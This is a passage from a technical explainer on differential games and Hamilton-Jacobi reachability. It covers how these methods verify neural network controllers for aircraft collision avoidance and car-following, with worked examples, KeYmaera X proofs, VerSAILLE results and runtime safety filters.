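The player who moves second determines the sign of x. If the opponent sees the controller's choice of u before choosing d, it picks d = −u, so x′ = −1 and x is −10 after 10 seconds. If the controller sees d before choosing u, it picks u = d, and x is +10 after 10 seconds.

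Now replace the product with a difference:

x′ = u − d

The controller's best choice is always u = 1 and the opponent's is always d = 1. Neither choice depends on the other, so x stays at 0 whichever player moves first.

The Isaacs condition generalises the difference between these two games. Write the dynamics as x′ = f(x, u, d), where x may now be a list of several numbers, and let p be a list of weights that expresses how much the controller wants each of them to increase. The condition is that for every state x and every p

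max_u min_d p·f(x, u, d) = min_d max_u p·f(x, u, d)

The controller moves first on the left side of the condition, and the opponent moves first on the right. The left side can never be larger, because a player who moves second can always ignore the other's move. For x′ = u·d and p = 1, the left side is −1 and the right side is 1, so the condition fails. For x′ = u − d, both sides are 0.

The condition holds whenever f is the sum of a part that contains only u and a part that contains only d. Bernhard notes that pursuit games satisfy it because each vehicle steers only itself. The condition can also hold when f doesn't separate this way. For example, if the players in the first game could choose any value between −1 and 1, the controller could pick u = 0 and hold x still, and both sides of the condition would be 0.

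In the game x′ = u·d, seeing the other player's current action determines who wins. The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University describes this benefit as a small advantage that makes the unsafe set slightly larger, which may be true for many vehicles.

The Isaacs condition concerns only the order of moves within a single instant, so information can still matter over longer periods. The drone in the corridor satisfies the condition, so it gains nothing from seeing the wind's current speed, but it loses within a second if it can't measure its own position.

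### The value function and the unsafe set

Computing which states are safe starts with a margin l(x) that is positive when the state x is acceptable and zero or negative in a collision. For two vehicles that must stay 5 miles apart, l could be their distance in miles minus 5. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin reached between time t and a final time T if the controller acts to maximize that smallest margin and the opponent acts to minimize it.

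Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the current formal version:

V(x, t) = inf_δ sup_u J

J is the score of the resulting path, here its smallest margin. Inf and sup mean the minimum and maximum, or the limits that the players can approach. The opponent moves second at every instant, even though the formula fixes δ before u, because δ is a rule for replying to u. For example, in the game x′ = u·d, the opponent can announce the rule "d = −u" in advance and still win.

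If V is positive, the controller has a safe answer to every strategy of the opponent. If V is negative, the opponent has a strategy that forces a failure. A value of exactly zero is ambiguous, because the players may only be able to get arbitrarily close to zero.

The equation for V comes from looking one short step ahead. Suppose at first that only the margin at time T counts, so that V(x, T) = l(x). During a short time Δ, the state moves to about x + f(x, u, d)·Δ, and the best the controller can guarantee from there is the value of that new state. So

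V(x, t) = max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)·Δ, t + Δ)

The ACAS X table is computed with the same kind of reasoning, but it averages over the intruder's possible moves, while this formula takes the worst one.

If V is smooth, its value at the new state is approximately

V(x, t) + Δ·(V_t + ∇V·f(x, u, d))

where V_t is the rate at which V changes with time and ∇V lists its slopes in each of the state variables. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dividing by Δ leaves

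V_t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) = 0

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, in which the slopes ∇V serve as the weights p. If the opponent moves first, max and min swap. Under the Isaacs condition, both orders give the same result, so the game has a single value.

A chase along a straight track is simple enough to check by hand. A runner flees at up to 3 metres per second from a pursuer who manages up to 5, and the pursuer wins if the gap x shrinks to 1 metre. Here x′ = u − d and l(x) = x − 1. Both run flat out, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres per second and

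V(x, t) = x − 1 − 2·(T − t)

V_t is then 2, the slope of V in x is 1, and the best rate the runner can guarantee is 3 − 5 = −2. Adding V_t to the slope times the rate gives 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the equation holds.

The unsafe set contains the states in which V is zero or negative. It includes gaps of up to 1 metre with no time left, 3 metres with one second left, and 21 metres with 10 seconds left. The calculation starts from capture and works backwards in time, so researchers call the result a backward reachable set. On the track, the set grows forever because the pursuer is faster. In other games it stops growing, and the states outside it are then safe for unlimited time.

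One correction is necessary when margins count along the way as well as at the end. Otherwise an aircraft could fly straight through another and emerge on the far side before time T with a healthy margin. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent freeze the motion at any moment, so that a collision can't be undone. The equation becomes

V_t + min(0, max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d)) = 0

and the guaranteed margin can only shrink as the time horizon gets longer.

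An opponent who can decide when to stop the motion as the game unfolds can win games it would lose if it had to announce the time beforehand. In an example from *Differential Hybrid Games*, a car starts 9 metres before a mark and drives at a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. The opponent must stop the motion at some time between 4 and 8 seconds, and the driver wins if the car is then within 1 metre of the mark. If the opponent announces the time beforehand, the driver can choose a speed to match. Otherwise, the opponent can check the car's position at 4.1 seconds. If the car isn't within 1 metre of the mark, the opponent stops the motion immediately and wins. If it is, the opponent waits until 7 seconds, when the car must be more than 1 metre past the mark.

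### Kinks in the solution

The derivation assumed that V is smooth, but it often isn't. An ownship at exactly the intruder's altitude may escape equally well by climbing or descending. Climbing would be better if it were slightly higher, and descending if it were slightly lower. The guaranteed margin rises in both directions, so the graph of V has a kink at equal altitude. V has no single slope there, so the equation has no ordinary meaning at that point.

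Ignoring the kinks would allow wrong solutions. For example, a walker in a corridor 2 metres long wants to leave by the nearer end at 1 metre per second. From position x, measured in metres from the middle, the walker needs 1 − |x| seconds. The corresponding equation requires a slope of 1 or −1 and a time of 0 at each end. This function satisfies it everywhere except at its peak. But a zigzag with several peaks and the same steepness also satisfies it between its kinks, and could give a time of 0 at the middle of the corridor, where the walker needs 1 second.

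Crandall and Lions found a criterion that selects the right function, called the viscosity solution. At a kink, they test the smooth curves that touch the graph there from above or below. Each curve's slope at that point must satisfy the equation as an inequality, in one direction for curves above and in the other for curves below. The peak of 1 − |x| passes this test, but the valleys of the zigzag fail it. Evans and Souganidis then applied the idea to differential games, whose equation Isaacs had found by intuition decades before anyone could justify it in general. Under suitable conditions, the value function is the only viscosity solution of Isaacs's equation.

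### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's best-known example, the driver of a car tries to run down a pedestrian in an unlimited, empty car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Only the pedestrian's position relative to the car matters, so two numbers describe the state.

Let R be the turning radius, γ the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and l the distance at which the car catches the pedestrian. Working backwards from the moment of capture shows that the car can win from every starting position if

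l > R·(√(1 − γ²) + γ·arcsin γ − 1)

Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second, has a turning radius of 10 metres, and catches anyone within 1 metre. If the pedestrian runs at 5 metres per second, the car needs a catching distance of more than 1.28 metres to guarantee a catch, so the pedestrian can dodge it forever from most starting positions. If the pedestrian runs at 3 metres per second, that threshold falls to 0.45 metres, and the car always catches them eventually.

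When the pedestrian can escape, a curve that Isaacs called a barrier separates the positions from which the car wins from those where the pedestrian is safe. The driver can keep a pedestrian on the losing side from crossing to safety but can't force one on the safe side across. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) proves that the barrier stays in the same place if the pedestrian may also choose to run more slowly. A safety analysis of this game can therefore assume that the pedestrian always runs at top speed.

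The game is hard because the driver's best move can be to drive away. A pedestrian standing close beside the car is inside its turning circle, so the driver has to make room before coming back. A pedestrian slightly further forward might be caught at once. The time to capture can therefore jump between neighbouring positions, which makes it difficult to compute accurately. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the margin V, which stays continuous even where the capture time jumps.

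Isaacs posed the problem in 1951, and in 1969 Breakwell and Merz were still presenting progress towards a complete solution. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) calls Merz's doctoral thesis a definitive work on the problem.

### Two aircraft and the cost of a grid

Merz also solved a game in which both players drive identical cars with limited turning circles. Mitchell and colleagues used it as a model of two aircraft that fly level at constant speed and avoid each other by turning. They put the evader at the origin and described the pursuer by its relative position x and y and its relative heading ψ:

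x′ = −v_e + v_p·cos ψ + ω_e·y

y′ = v_p·sin ψ − ω_e·x

ψ′ = ω_p − ω_e

Here v_e and v_p are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer, and ω_e and ω_p are the turn rates they choose. The terms with ω_e·y and ω_e·x appear because the coordinate frame rotates with the evader. No term contains both turn rates, so the Isaacs condition holds.

The team solved the equation on a grid with 126 points in each dimension, about 2 million in all, and compared the edge of the unsafe set with about 240,000 points calculated from Merz's exact solution. The average error was less than 3% of the width of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell width. Merz's game remains a standard test, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which presents a method based on random sampling, includes it as a numerical example.

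Mitchell and colleagues then tried the method on recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the pursuer, and reported a conflict if either was inside the other's unsafe set. In one case, a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco came into conflict with one from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller resolved it by telling the first to descend. In about 1,600 such tests, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. That low number is encouraging for a method that assumes a hostile pursuer, although controllers keep most aircraft so far apart that they seldom come close to each other's unsafe sets.

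The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 126 points per dimension, adding a fourth variable, such as relative altitude, raises the total to about 250 million points, and six variables raise it to 4 trillion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work comfortably with up to three dimensions and slowly with four or five. A computer with 126 times the speed and memory could handle only one more dimension. This is a major reason researchers now approximate value functions with neural networks.

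Bernhard explains why the grid is hard to avoid. In a problem with one decision-maker, Pontryagin's maximum principle allows a search for the best path by following individual paths. Games have no equivalent principle for strategies that react. The slopes of V can change suddenly along an optimal path, and finding where this happens requires knowing all the neighbouring paths too. Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are an important exception.

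A grid calculation also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. Mitchell and colleagues designed their method to be as accurate as possible, but its errors can go in either direction, so a state just outside the computed unsafe set might be unsafe. The aircraft proof has no such error. It also treats quantities such as a_lo and c as symbols, so one theorem covers all their permitted values, whereas a grid calculation must be repeated for each combination.

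*Differential Hybrid Games* offers a way to get exact results for differential games without solving the equation. Someone proposes a function g and proves that in every state the controller has an action u such that

∇g·f(x, u, d) ≥ 0 for every d

The controller can then keep g from falling, so if g ≥ 0 at the start, it stays that way. This makes g ≥ 0 an invariant, like the safe region in the aircraft proof. For instance, if x′ = −1 + 2u + d and both players choose values between −1 and 1, the controller picks u = 1. Then x′ = 1 + d, which is never negative, so x can't fall. The expression ∇g·f is the one in Isaacs's equation, but an inequality is much easier to satisfy than an equality, so the difficulty is now in finding a good g rather than computing V.

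### Where the aircraft proof fits

The two-aircraft game of Mitchell and colleagues is a differential game because both players can adjust their turn rates continuously. Cleaveland and colleagues proved their theorem for a hybrid game, in which the players make discrete decisions. Some situations need both kinds of interaction, and *Differential Hybrid Games* combines them in one logic.

Its main example is an airship that must avoid obstacles in a strong wind. Turbulence acts on the airship continuously, while the prevailing wind and the next obstacle change only occasionally. Suppose the propeller gives a speed of ¾, turbulence can reach ½, the wind blows at 1, and the obstacle has a radius of 1. The airship can't hold its position against the wind, but it can always move sideways at ¾ − ½ = ¼. It needs 4 units of time to move sideways by the obstacle's radius, and the wind carries it 4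 units downwind in that time. The airship provably has a winning strategy if it starts outside a wedge that contains the obstacle and comes to a point 4 units upwind of its centre. The opponent may change the wind and obstacle as often as it likes, provided the airship is outside the new wedge each time.

In the aircraft game, the relative climb rate changes at the rate a_o − a_i, the ownship's acceleration minus the intruder's, which has the same form as x′ = u − d. If both pilots could adjust continuously, neither could guarantee a better outcome by seeing the other's current acceleration. But the ownship has to keep its choice for a while, like the drone with its fixed schedule.

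ACAS X has to commit to its move first because it doesn't track the intruder's acceleration. It could estimate the acceleration from successive velocities, but the intruder might have changed it by then.

This commitment is only a small disadvantage for the ownship in the basic theorem, where it just needs to climb fast enough. The strategy already allows for the strongest possible intruder, and if the next turn comes late, the ownship climbs faster than necessary. With a_lo = g/4 and c = g/8, an ownship that could see the intruder's acceleration could accelerate at g/4 instead of 3g/8 against an intruder in level flight. It would still have to be capable of 3g/8, in case the intruder climbed as hard as it could.

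The commitment is a greater disadvantage when advisories only need to be safeable, because the ownship must then avoid climbing too fast as well as too slowly, much as the drone must avoid straying to either side. The theorem for safeable advisories therefore has a stricter limit on the intruder's acceleration.

The other choices in the game also belong to one side or the other, and each assignment affects what the theorem means.

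| Choice | Who makes it | If the other side made it |
|---|---|---|
| Which advisory to issue, among those that pass the safety test | Intruder's side | The theorem would only promise that some suitable advisory exists |
| The ownship's acceleration | Ownship | The claim would cover inattentive pilots and be false |
| The intruder's acceleration | Intruder's side | The theorem would assume an intruder that helps |
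| How long each stretch of motion lasts and when the game ends | Intruder's side | The ownship could win by stopping the game at the start |

The game lets the intruder's side choose the ownship's advisory, although a real intruder has no access to the other aircraft's computer, so that the theorem doesn't depend on how ACAS X chooses. If the ownship chose, the proof would only need to show that one advisory was safe each time, and a real system that picked another might still cause a collision. The designers of ACAS X revise its table from time to time. With the choice on the intruder's side, they can replace the table with a new version or a neural network, and the theorem still applies as long as every advisory passes the test and the pilot flies the winning strategy.

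## From the existence of a safe strategy to the safety of a given network

The aircraft theorem guarantees that the ownship has a winning strategy, but not that a particular pilot or neural network follows one. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, describe a small game in which the difference is easy to see. Two players stand at opposite ends of a cart, and each pushes or pulls it along a track. The cart's position changes at the rate x′ = L + R. The left-hand player sets L to −1 or 1, the right-hand player then sets R to −1 or 1, and the left-hand player decides how long the cart rolls. If the cart starts at x₀, the claim that the right-hand player can keep it there is

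[( (L := −1 ∪ L := 1); (R := −1 ∪ R := 1)^d; {x′ = L + R} )∗] x = x₀

The claim is true because the right-hand player can always choose R = −L. But a right-hand player who always chooses 1 loses as soon as the left-hand player also chooses 1.

To check whether a given policy is safe, we replace the choice inside the d with that policy. The resulting formula is true for R := −L and false for R := 1. In both cases only the left-hand player still has a choice, so the formula no longer describes a game. Bohrer and Platzer proved that the guarantee still holds after this replacement for any winning strategy extracted from a proof in their version of the logic.

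If a neural network N flies the aircraft, the ownship's free choice a_o := ∗ becomes a_o := N(state). The claim then changes from "some acceleration is safe against every permitted intruder" to "the network's acceleration is safe against every permitted intruder". The second claim can be false even when the first is true.

A test of the network should accept every action known to be safe, not only the one chosen by the strategy from the proof. Almost every network would fail a test that required an exact match. In the worked example, the proved strategy accelerates at exactly 3g/8, or 0.375g, but a network that accelerates at 0.38g is equally safe.

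### The control envelope of a following car

A control envelope provides that standard because it lists every action proved safe in each state. The running example in Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, is a car following another car that drives at constant speed in a single lane.

Let d be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which it closes, and B the strongest braking available. The following car needs v²/(2B) metres to get rid of its closing speed, so it can avoid a collision only if

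2B·d ≥ v²

With braking at 5 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the gap must be at least 400/10 = 40 metres. From 39 metres, a car that brakes fully still hits the one in front at about 3 metres per second.

This inequality is the invariant. Whether an action is safe also depends on how long the car is committed to it. If the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds, an acceleration a is safe if the car could still brake in time after T seconds of it:

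d − v·T − ½·a·T² > (v + a·T)²/(2B)

A further condition covers cars that stop closing before the T seconds are over, since the gap is then smallest somewhere in between.

Suppose T is half a second and the gap is 55 metres. Coasting leaves 45 metres at the next decision, more than the 40 needed, so the envelope permits it. The envelope also permits accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, which leaves 44.75 metres at a closing speed of 21 metres per second, where 44.1 are needed. It rules out accelerating at 3, which leaves 44.6 metres where 46.2 are needed. From 48 metres, coasting is no longer safe, but braking at 1 metre per second squared is enough. At 40 metres, only full braking is safe.

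Teuber and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car never hits the one in front if it always picks an action from this envelope, however long the trip. The envelope allows both constant braking and braking as late as possible. A network can therefore learn to save fuel or keep passengers comfortable, as long as its actions stay inside the envelope.

Every permitted action must be safe against everything the environment may do, so the claim no longer contains an existential quantifier. Teuber and colleagues can therefore state it in differential dynamic logic, which is differential game logic without the d operator.

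### How VerSAILLE checks a network

Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE. It has four steps:

1. An expert or a program finds an envelope and an invariant, and KeYmaera X checks the proof that every controller within the envelope is safe.
2. A program called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor, which is a formula about one state and one action. If the formula is true, the envelope permits that action in that state.
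3. A verification tool searches for a state s that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action N(s) violates the monitor.
4. If no such state exists, the network is safe for unlimited time.

The last step follows by induction. The invariant holds at the start. In every state where it holds, the network's action satisfies the monitor, so the envelope permits the action. The proof of the envelope guarantees that the cars don't collide before the next decision and that the invariant still holds at that point. The same reasoning applies to every later decision.

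Only the proof in step 1 uses the physics of the encounter. The tool in step 3 checks single decisions and doesn't need to predict where they lead. Closed-loop verification, by contrast, usually predicts how the network and the physical system evolve together. Small errors in the prediction build up, so the verification covers only a limited time, often seconds.

A state that fails the test doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. The envelope may be stricter than necessary, or the network may never reach that state. Researchers therefore run simulations from the failing states to see which end in a collision.

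### Searching all the inputs of a network

The search in step 3 has to cover infinitely many states. This is possible because a ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input among states that activate the same units. A network with 270 units has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations of active units, although most never occur.

Existing tools could search these pieces, but only for requirements made up of linear inequalities. The car's invariant contains v², and the monitors for aircraft are much more complicated. Teuber and colleagues developed an algorithm called Mosaic for such nonlinear requirements. It first replaces each curve with straight lines, chosen so that the search may report false violations but can't miss real ones. An existing tool then finds every region of states that might violate the requirement. Finally, Mosaic removes the false violations by checking each region against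 the original curve, which takes little computation because the network is linear there.

Mosaic also avoids repeated work. For one of the aircraft networks, writing out all the combinations of linear conditions in the requirement could have produced 39 trillion cases. Mosaic reduced them to about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues first tried the method on networks that control the following car. A network with 256 units chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions the search had identified, and repeated this once. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

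Certifying the retrained network everywhere else took 124 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the states. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and showed that the car was safe for a tenth of a second.

### Results for aircraft networks

For the aircraft test, Teuber and colleagues used Jeannin and colleagues' proof for an intruder in straight flight as the envelope. They tested eight of the VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against intruders in level flight. Each network had six layers of 45 units. The test covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, ownship climb and descent rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute, and 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation.

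| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
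| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

Teuber and colleagues plot one collision for each of the six unsafe networks. In five of these collisions, the network reverses the direction of the previous advisory. In one case, the ownship had an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network changed it to a descent at the same rate. A near mid-air collision followed 6 seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented it.

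The number of regions doesn't measure how often a network would fail in service. A region can be large or tiny, and the search doesn't account for how likely aircraft are to enter it. A later advisory might also correct some of the failures, as with the ACAS X table.

The two positive results are limited in scope. The test ignored the output "clear of conflict", as the earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues had done, so a network that never issued an advisory would have passed. Each network also handles only one previous advisory. If the "do not climb" network issues an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the next decision comes from the network for that advisory, which has 49,428 counterexample regions. A guarantee for a whole encounter would require every network to pass.

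The two safe networks also failed once the intruder was climbing or descending. In one case, the network switched from "do not climb" to a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a near mid-air collision followed. This part of the search was not exhaustive. Like the aircraft game, it treated advised climb rates as relative to the intruder, so these failures depend partly on that interpretation.

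### Cars that brake without warning

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied the method to a harder version of car-following. The other car can brake or accelerate at any moment, within limits, and the controlled car may not always have its full braking power. The invariant compares where the two cars would stop if the other car braked as hard as possible and the controlled car braked as weakly as the model allows.

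Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the controlled car can count on braking at 5 metres per second squared, and the car in front can brake at 8. The controlled car needs 900/10 = 90 metres to stop and the car in front needs 900/16 = 56.25, so the gap must be more than 33.75 metres. If the controlled car is to coast for another half second before braking, it needs another 15 metres of gap. If the car in front were certain to keep its speed, the two could drive bumper to bumper.

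Prebet and colleagues trained a network in highway-env, a driving simulator, and found 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The simulated drivers seldom brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

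The team then trained a second network with 32 units. In every control round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated test runs with a braking car in front, but verification found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. From these regions, the simulator produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

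A few of these crashes were artefacts of the simulator, which advances time in steps. In 181 of the ordinary runs and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked fully, which the proof rules out. With smaller steps, full braking no longer led to a crash, but in almost all of these cases the network's own action still did.

The second network is much smaller than the aircraft networks of 2024 because the search time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance in which none was both complete and scalable. They avoid the problem by correcting a network instead of proving it correct. Their safety nets combine a network with a small table of the inputs for which its advisory differs from that of the original score table.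 At run time, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

The best networks matched at least 97% of the original table. The complete system for VerticalCAS was more than ten times smaller than the original, and a version for horizontal turns was almost a thousand times smaller. The combination is correct at every grid point by construction, but Christensen and colleagues didn't check the states between grid points. An earlier version of the idea covered continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

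Even a network that matches the table may fail to avoid collisions, because it reproduces the table's mistakes. Jeannin and colleagues found many millions of grid points at which an early ACAS X table gave the wrong advisory.

### A network against a manoeuvring intruder

The 2024 aircraft test assumed that the intruder flies straight, but much of it would carry over to the game by Cleaveland and colleagues. The game uses the same safe region and allows any advisory that passes the safe-region test. Whenever the invariant holds, an advisory network must therefore still give an advisory that passes this test.

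However, the search would have to be widened to include every vertical speed the intruder can reach, because an intruder flying level now may be climbing a second later. The two safe networks failed against climbing and descending intruders, which suggests that they would not pass.

The pilot's part of the guarantee would also change. In the game, accelerating at g/4 is no longer always enough, so checking the advisory network alone proves nothing about the flight. Suppose a second network controls the vertical acceleration. For an advisory to climb that must be safe forever, the strategy from the proof extends to an envelope:

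a_lo + c ≤ a_o ≤ a_max while v < v_lo

c ≤ a_o ≤ a_max once v ≥ v_lo

Here c is the limit on the intruder's acceleration, and v is the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder. Every acceleration in these ranges is safe, because climbing faster than the strategy requires can only increase the separation. If a_lo is g/4, c is g/8 and a_max is g/2, the network must keep the ownship's acceleration between 3g/8 and g/2 until the ownship reaches the advised relative climb rate, and between g/8 and g/2 from then on.

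A network that had learned to comply with ordinary advisories by accelerating at g/4 would violate the first condition every time. Many of these violations would be harmless, because an aircraft with an intruder 10 miles ahead has time to climb gently. A more permissive envelope would take the distance into account, but it would need its own proof. For advisories that only have to be safeable, the envelope would also need a lower ceiling.

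As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a check for the aircraft game. Teuber and colleagues did something similar for the airship in wind from *Differential Hybrid Games*, by converting the game into a one-player model and checking a network against it. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) is the closest work on games. One player controls the system, and the other disturbs its sensing, computation and actuators. A proof then also covers rounding errors, which VerSAILLE leaves out because it assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. However, the opponent represents small errors rather than a second pilot.

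### Deriving envelopes from games

Experts wrote the envelopes for the cars and aircraft by hand. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) shows how a program can derive some envelopes by solving a game. Its example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position p with speed v, and at least every T seconds it chooses whether to accelerate at A or brake at B. The user describes the motion, the two actions and the safety requirement, but leaves out the conditions under which the train can stay safe and those under which it may accelerate.

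To find the first condition, the program treats the controller as a player who picks one of the two actions in each round. The opponent decides how long each round lasts and how many there are. The train can stay safe from exactly those states in which the controller wins:

I = [( (a := A ∪ a := −B)^d; motion )∗] p < e

An action is then permissible if I still holds after one round of it:

G(action) = [action; motion] I

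These two formulas define the most permissive envelope possible, but they are of no use to a computer on board until someone turns them into ordinary arithmetic. The obstacle is the loop, which can run any number of times. The program replaces the game with one that is easier to solve and at least as hard for the controller to win. In this example, the controller may now only brake, so the many rounds merge into a single stretch of braking. The answer is

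e − p > v²/(2B)

A controller that wins the harder game also wins the original game, so the answer is safe. In this case the answer is also the best possible, because if immediate braking can't save the train, no other action can. In other problems the controller has to switch between actions, so the program searches for strategies with a limited number of switches.

The condition for acceleration follows from a single round:

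e − p > v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2B)

A train travelling at 20 metres per second with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 2 takes 200 metres to brake to a stop, but it may accelerate only if more than 261.5 metres remain.

The train's opponent controls only time. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to every game that differential game logic can express, including those in which the opponent also chooses actions. Its "subvalue map" attaches a formula to each point in the game, describing states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game. At each decision, the envelope permits exactly the actions that lead to a state where the next formula is true.

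One of their examples is a game about a number x that must stay positive. In each round, the controller has two options. It can add a to the speed v as many times as it likes, including not at all, or it can lower v by 1 and then choose a new value for a. The opponent then lets x change at the rate v for as long as it wants. The formulas come from working backwards:

- Before x starts to change, the controller needs x > 0 and v ≥ 0. If v were negative, the opponent would wait until x fell to zero.
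- Lowering v by 1 is therefore safe only if x > 0 and v ≥ 1.
- The option of adding a is safe if x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0. If v is negative, the controller has to keep adding until it isn't.

With v = −3 and a = 2, the controller must add at least twice. With v = 0 and a = −2, it must choose the first option and add nothing. With v = 5, it can do many things and pursue other aims.

An envelope that ever leaves the controller without a permitted action has the same flaw as the bounded-time aircraft theorem. Kabra and colleagues therefore require the formulas to guarantee at least one safe action each time the controller makes a decision. In 2026, Kabra and colleagues applied the same requirement to the envelopes that GPT-5 proposed.

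They proved in 2025 that every such game has a most permissive subvalue map, but its formulas may be too complicated to evaluate quickly. Their program uses simpler formulas so that a computer can check an action while the system is running, though these may rule out some safe actions.

### The same monitor as a safety filter

A monitor can also protect a network that nobody has verified, or one that has failed verification. Each time the network proposes an action, a safety filter evaluates the monitor's formula with the latest measurements. The filter allows the action if the formula is true and substitutes another if it is false. For example, if the following car had a gap of 48 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the filter would reject a proposal to coast.

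The simplest substitute is a fixed fallback such as full braking. If the network ranks its possible actions, the filter can instead take the highest-ranked one that passes the monitor's check. Neither method requires inspecting the network's internals, so both work for networks of any size. Verification in advance is still preferable where no obvious fallback exists, and it lets the network run without a second system to monitor it.

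Prebet and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on the first of their two highway networks. When the car in front made emergency stops, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a filter and in none with either filter. Both filters also raised its average score from 5.4 to 16.5. All the starting positions satisfied the invariant, which matters because no filter can prevent a crash when the car is already too close to stop.

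A filter based on a proof assumes that the car behaves as the model describes. In the simulator's default configuration, for instance, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 will respond by speeding up to 15. A filter that relied on this command as its fallback could therefore cause a crash. Prebet and colleagues noticed the mismatch and changed the configuration before training their networks.

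ModelPlex can derive a second monitor that checks whether the observed motion fits the model. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the filter in most states. The team reduced the check to testing whether the state satisfied the invariant, and had to loosen that test because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The proof applies to the written specification and not to the simulator, so the absence of crashes is partly an experimental finding.

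The filter also needs correct numbers. If the following car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 50 metres instead of 40 to lose a closing speed of 20 metres per second. If it brakes as assumed but its sensors can be wrong by 2 metres and 1 metre per second, the true closing speed may be 21 metres per second. That requires a gap of 44.1 metres, so the measured gap must be at least 46.1. The monitor can allow for known limits on such errors by braking earlier. If an error exceeds those limits, the filter can approve unsafe actions without any sign that something is wrong.

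For many systems, the equations of motion are uncertain. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, consider models in which a neural network corrects the textbook equations. Their algorithms compute inner and outer approximations of the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system safe forever. A filter could use the inner approximation as its invariant, but the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the learned correction.

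## Continuous motion, periodic decisions and jumps in a network's output

An aircraft moves continuously, but a neural network that steers it runs at intervals, and its advice can switch from climbing to descending even when its inputs have hardly changed. A proof about differential equations may assume that the controller detects changes instantly, varies its output smoothly, or calculates with exact numbers. Neural policies violate some of these assumptions, but not every violation undermines the proof.

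### Noticing a limit at once or a second later

Timing matters most for safeable advisories, where the ownship must keep its climb rate relative to the intruder, v, between a lower limit v_lo and an upper limit v_up. For an advisory to climb, the strategy that Cleaveland and colleagues proved safe is

a_o = a_lo + c if v ≤ v_lo

a_o = 0 if v_lo ≤ v ≤ v_up

a_o = −c if v ≥ v_up

where c is the limit on the intruder's acceleration and a_lo is usually g/4. While the ownship's acceleration is zero, the intruder can push v towards either limit. The proof therefore relies on the ownship learning the exact moment at which v reaches one. The model provides this signal by dividing the climb rates into three ranges that touch at the limits. The motion must stop at the edge of a range, and the ownship then chooses again. Engineers call this an event-triggered design.

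A network that runs once a second gets no such signal. Suppose v is just above v_lo when the network runs, and the intruder then accelerates upwards at g/8, about 4 feet per second squared. After one second, v is 4 feet per second too low and the ownship has lost ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 feet of height compared with what the proof assumes. After five seconds, v is 20 feet per second too low and the loss is 50 feet, half the required vertical separation. The ownship loses more height while it recovers its climb rate, which brings the total loss to about 3 feet for the one-second delay and 75 feet for the five-second delay.

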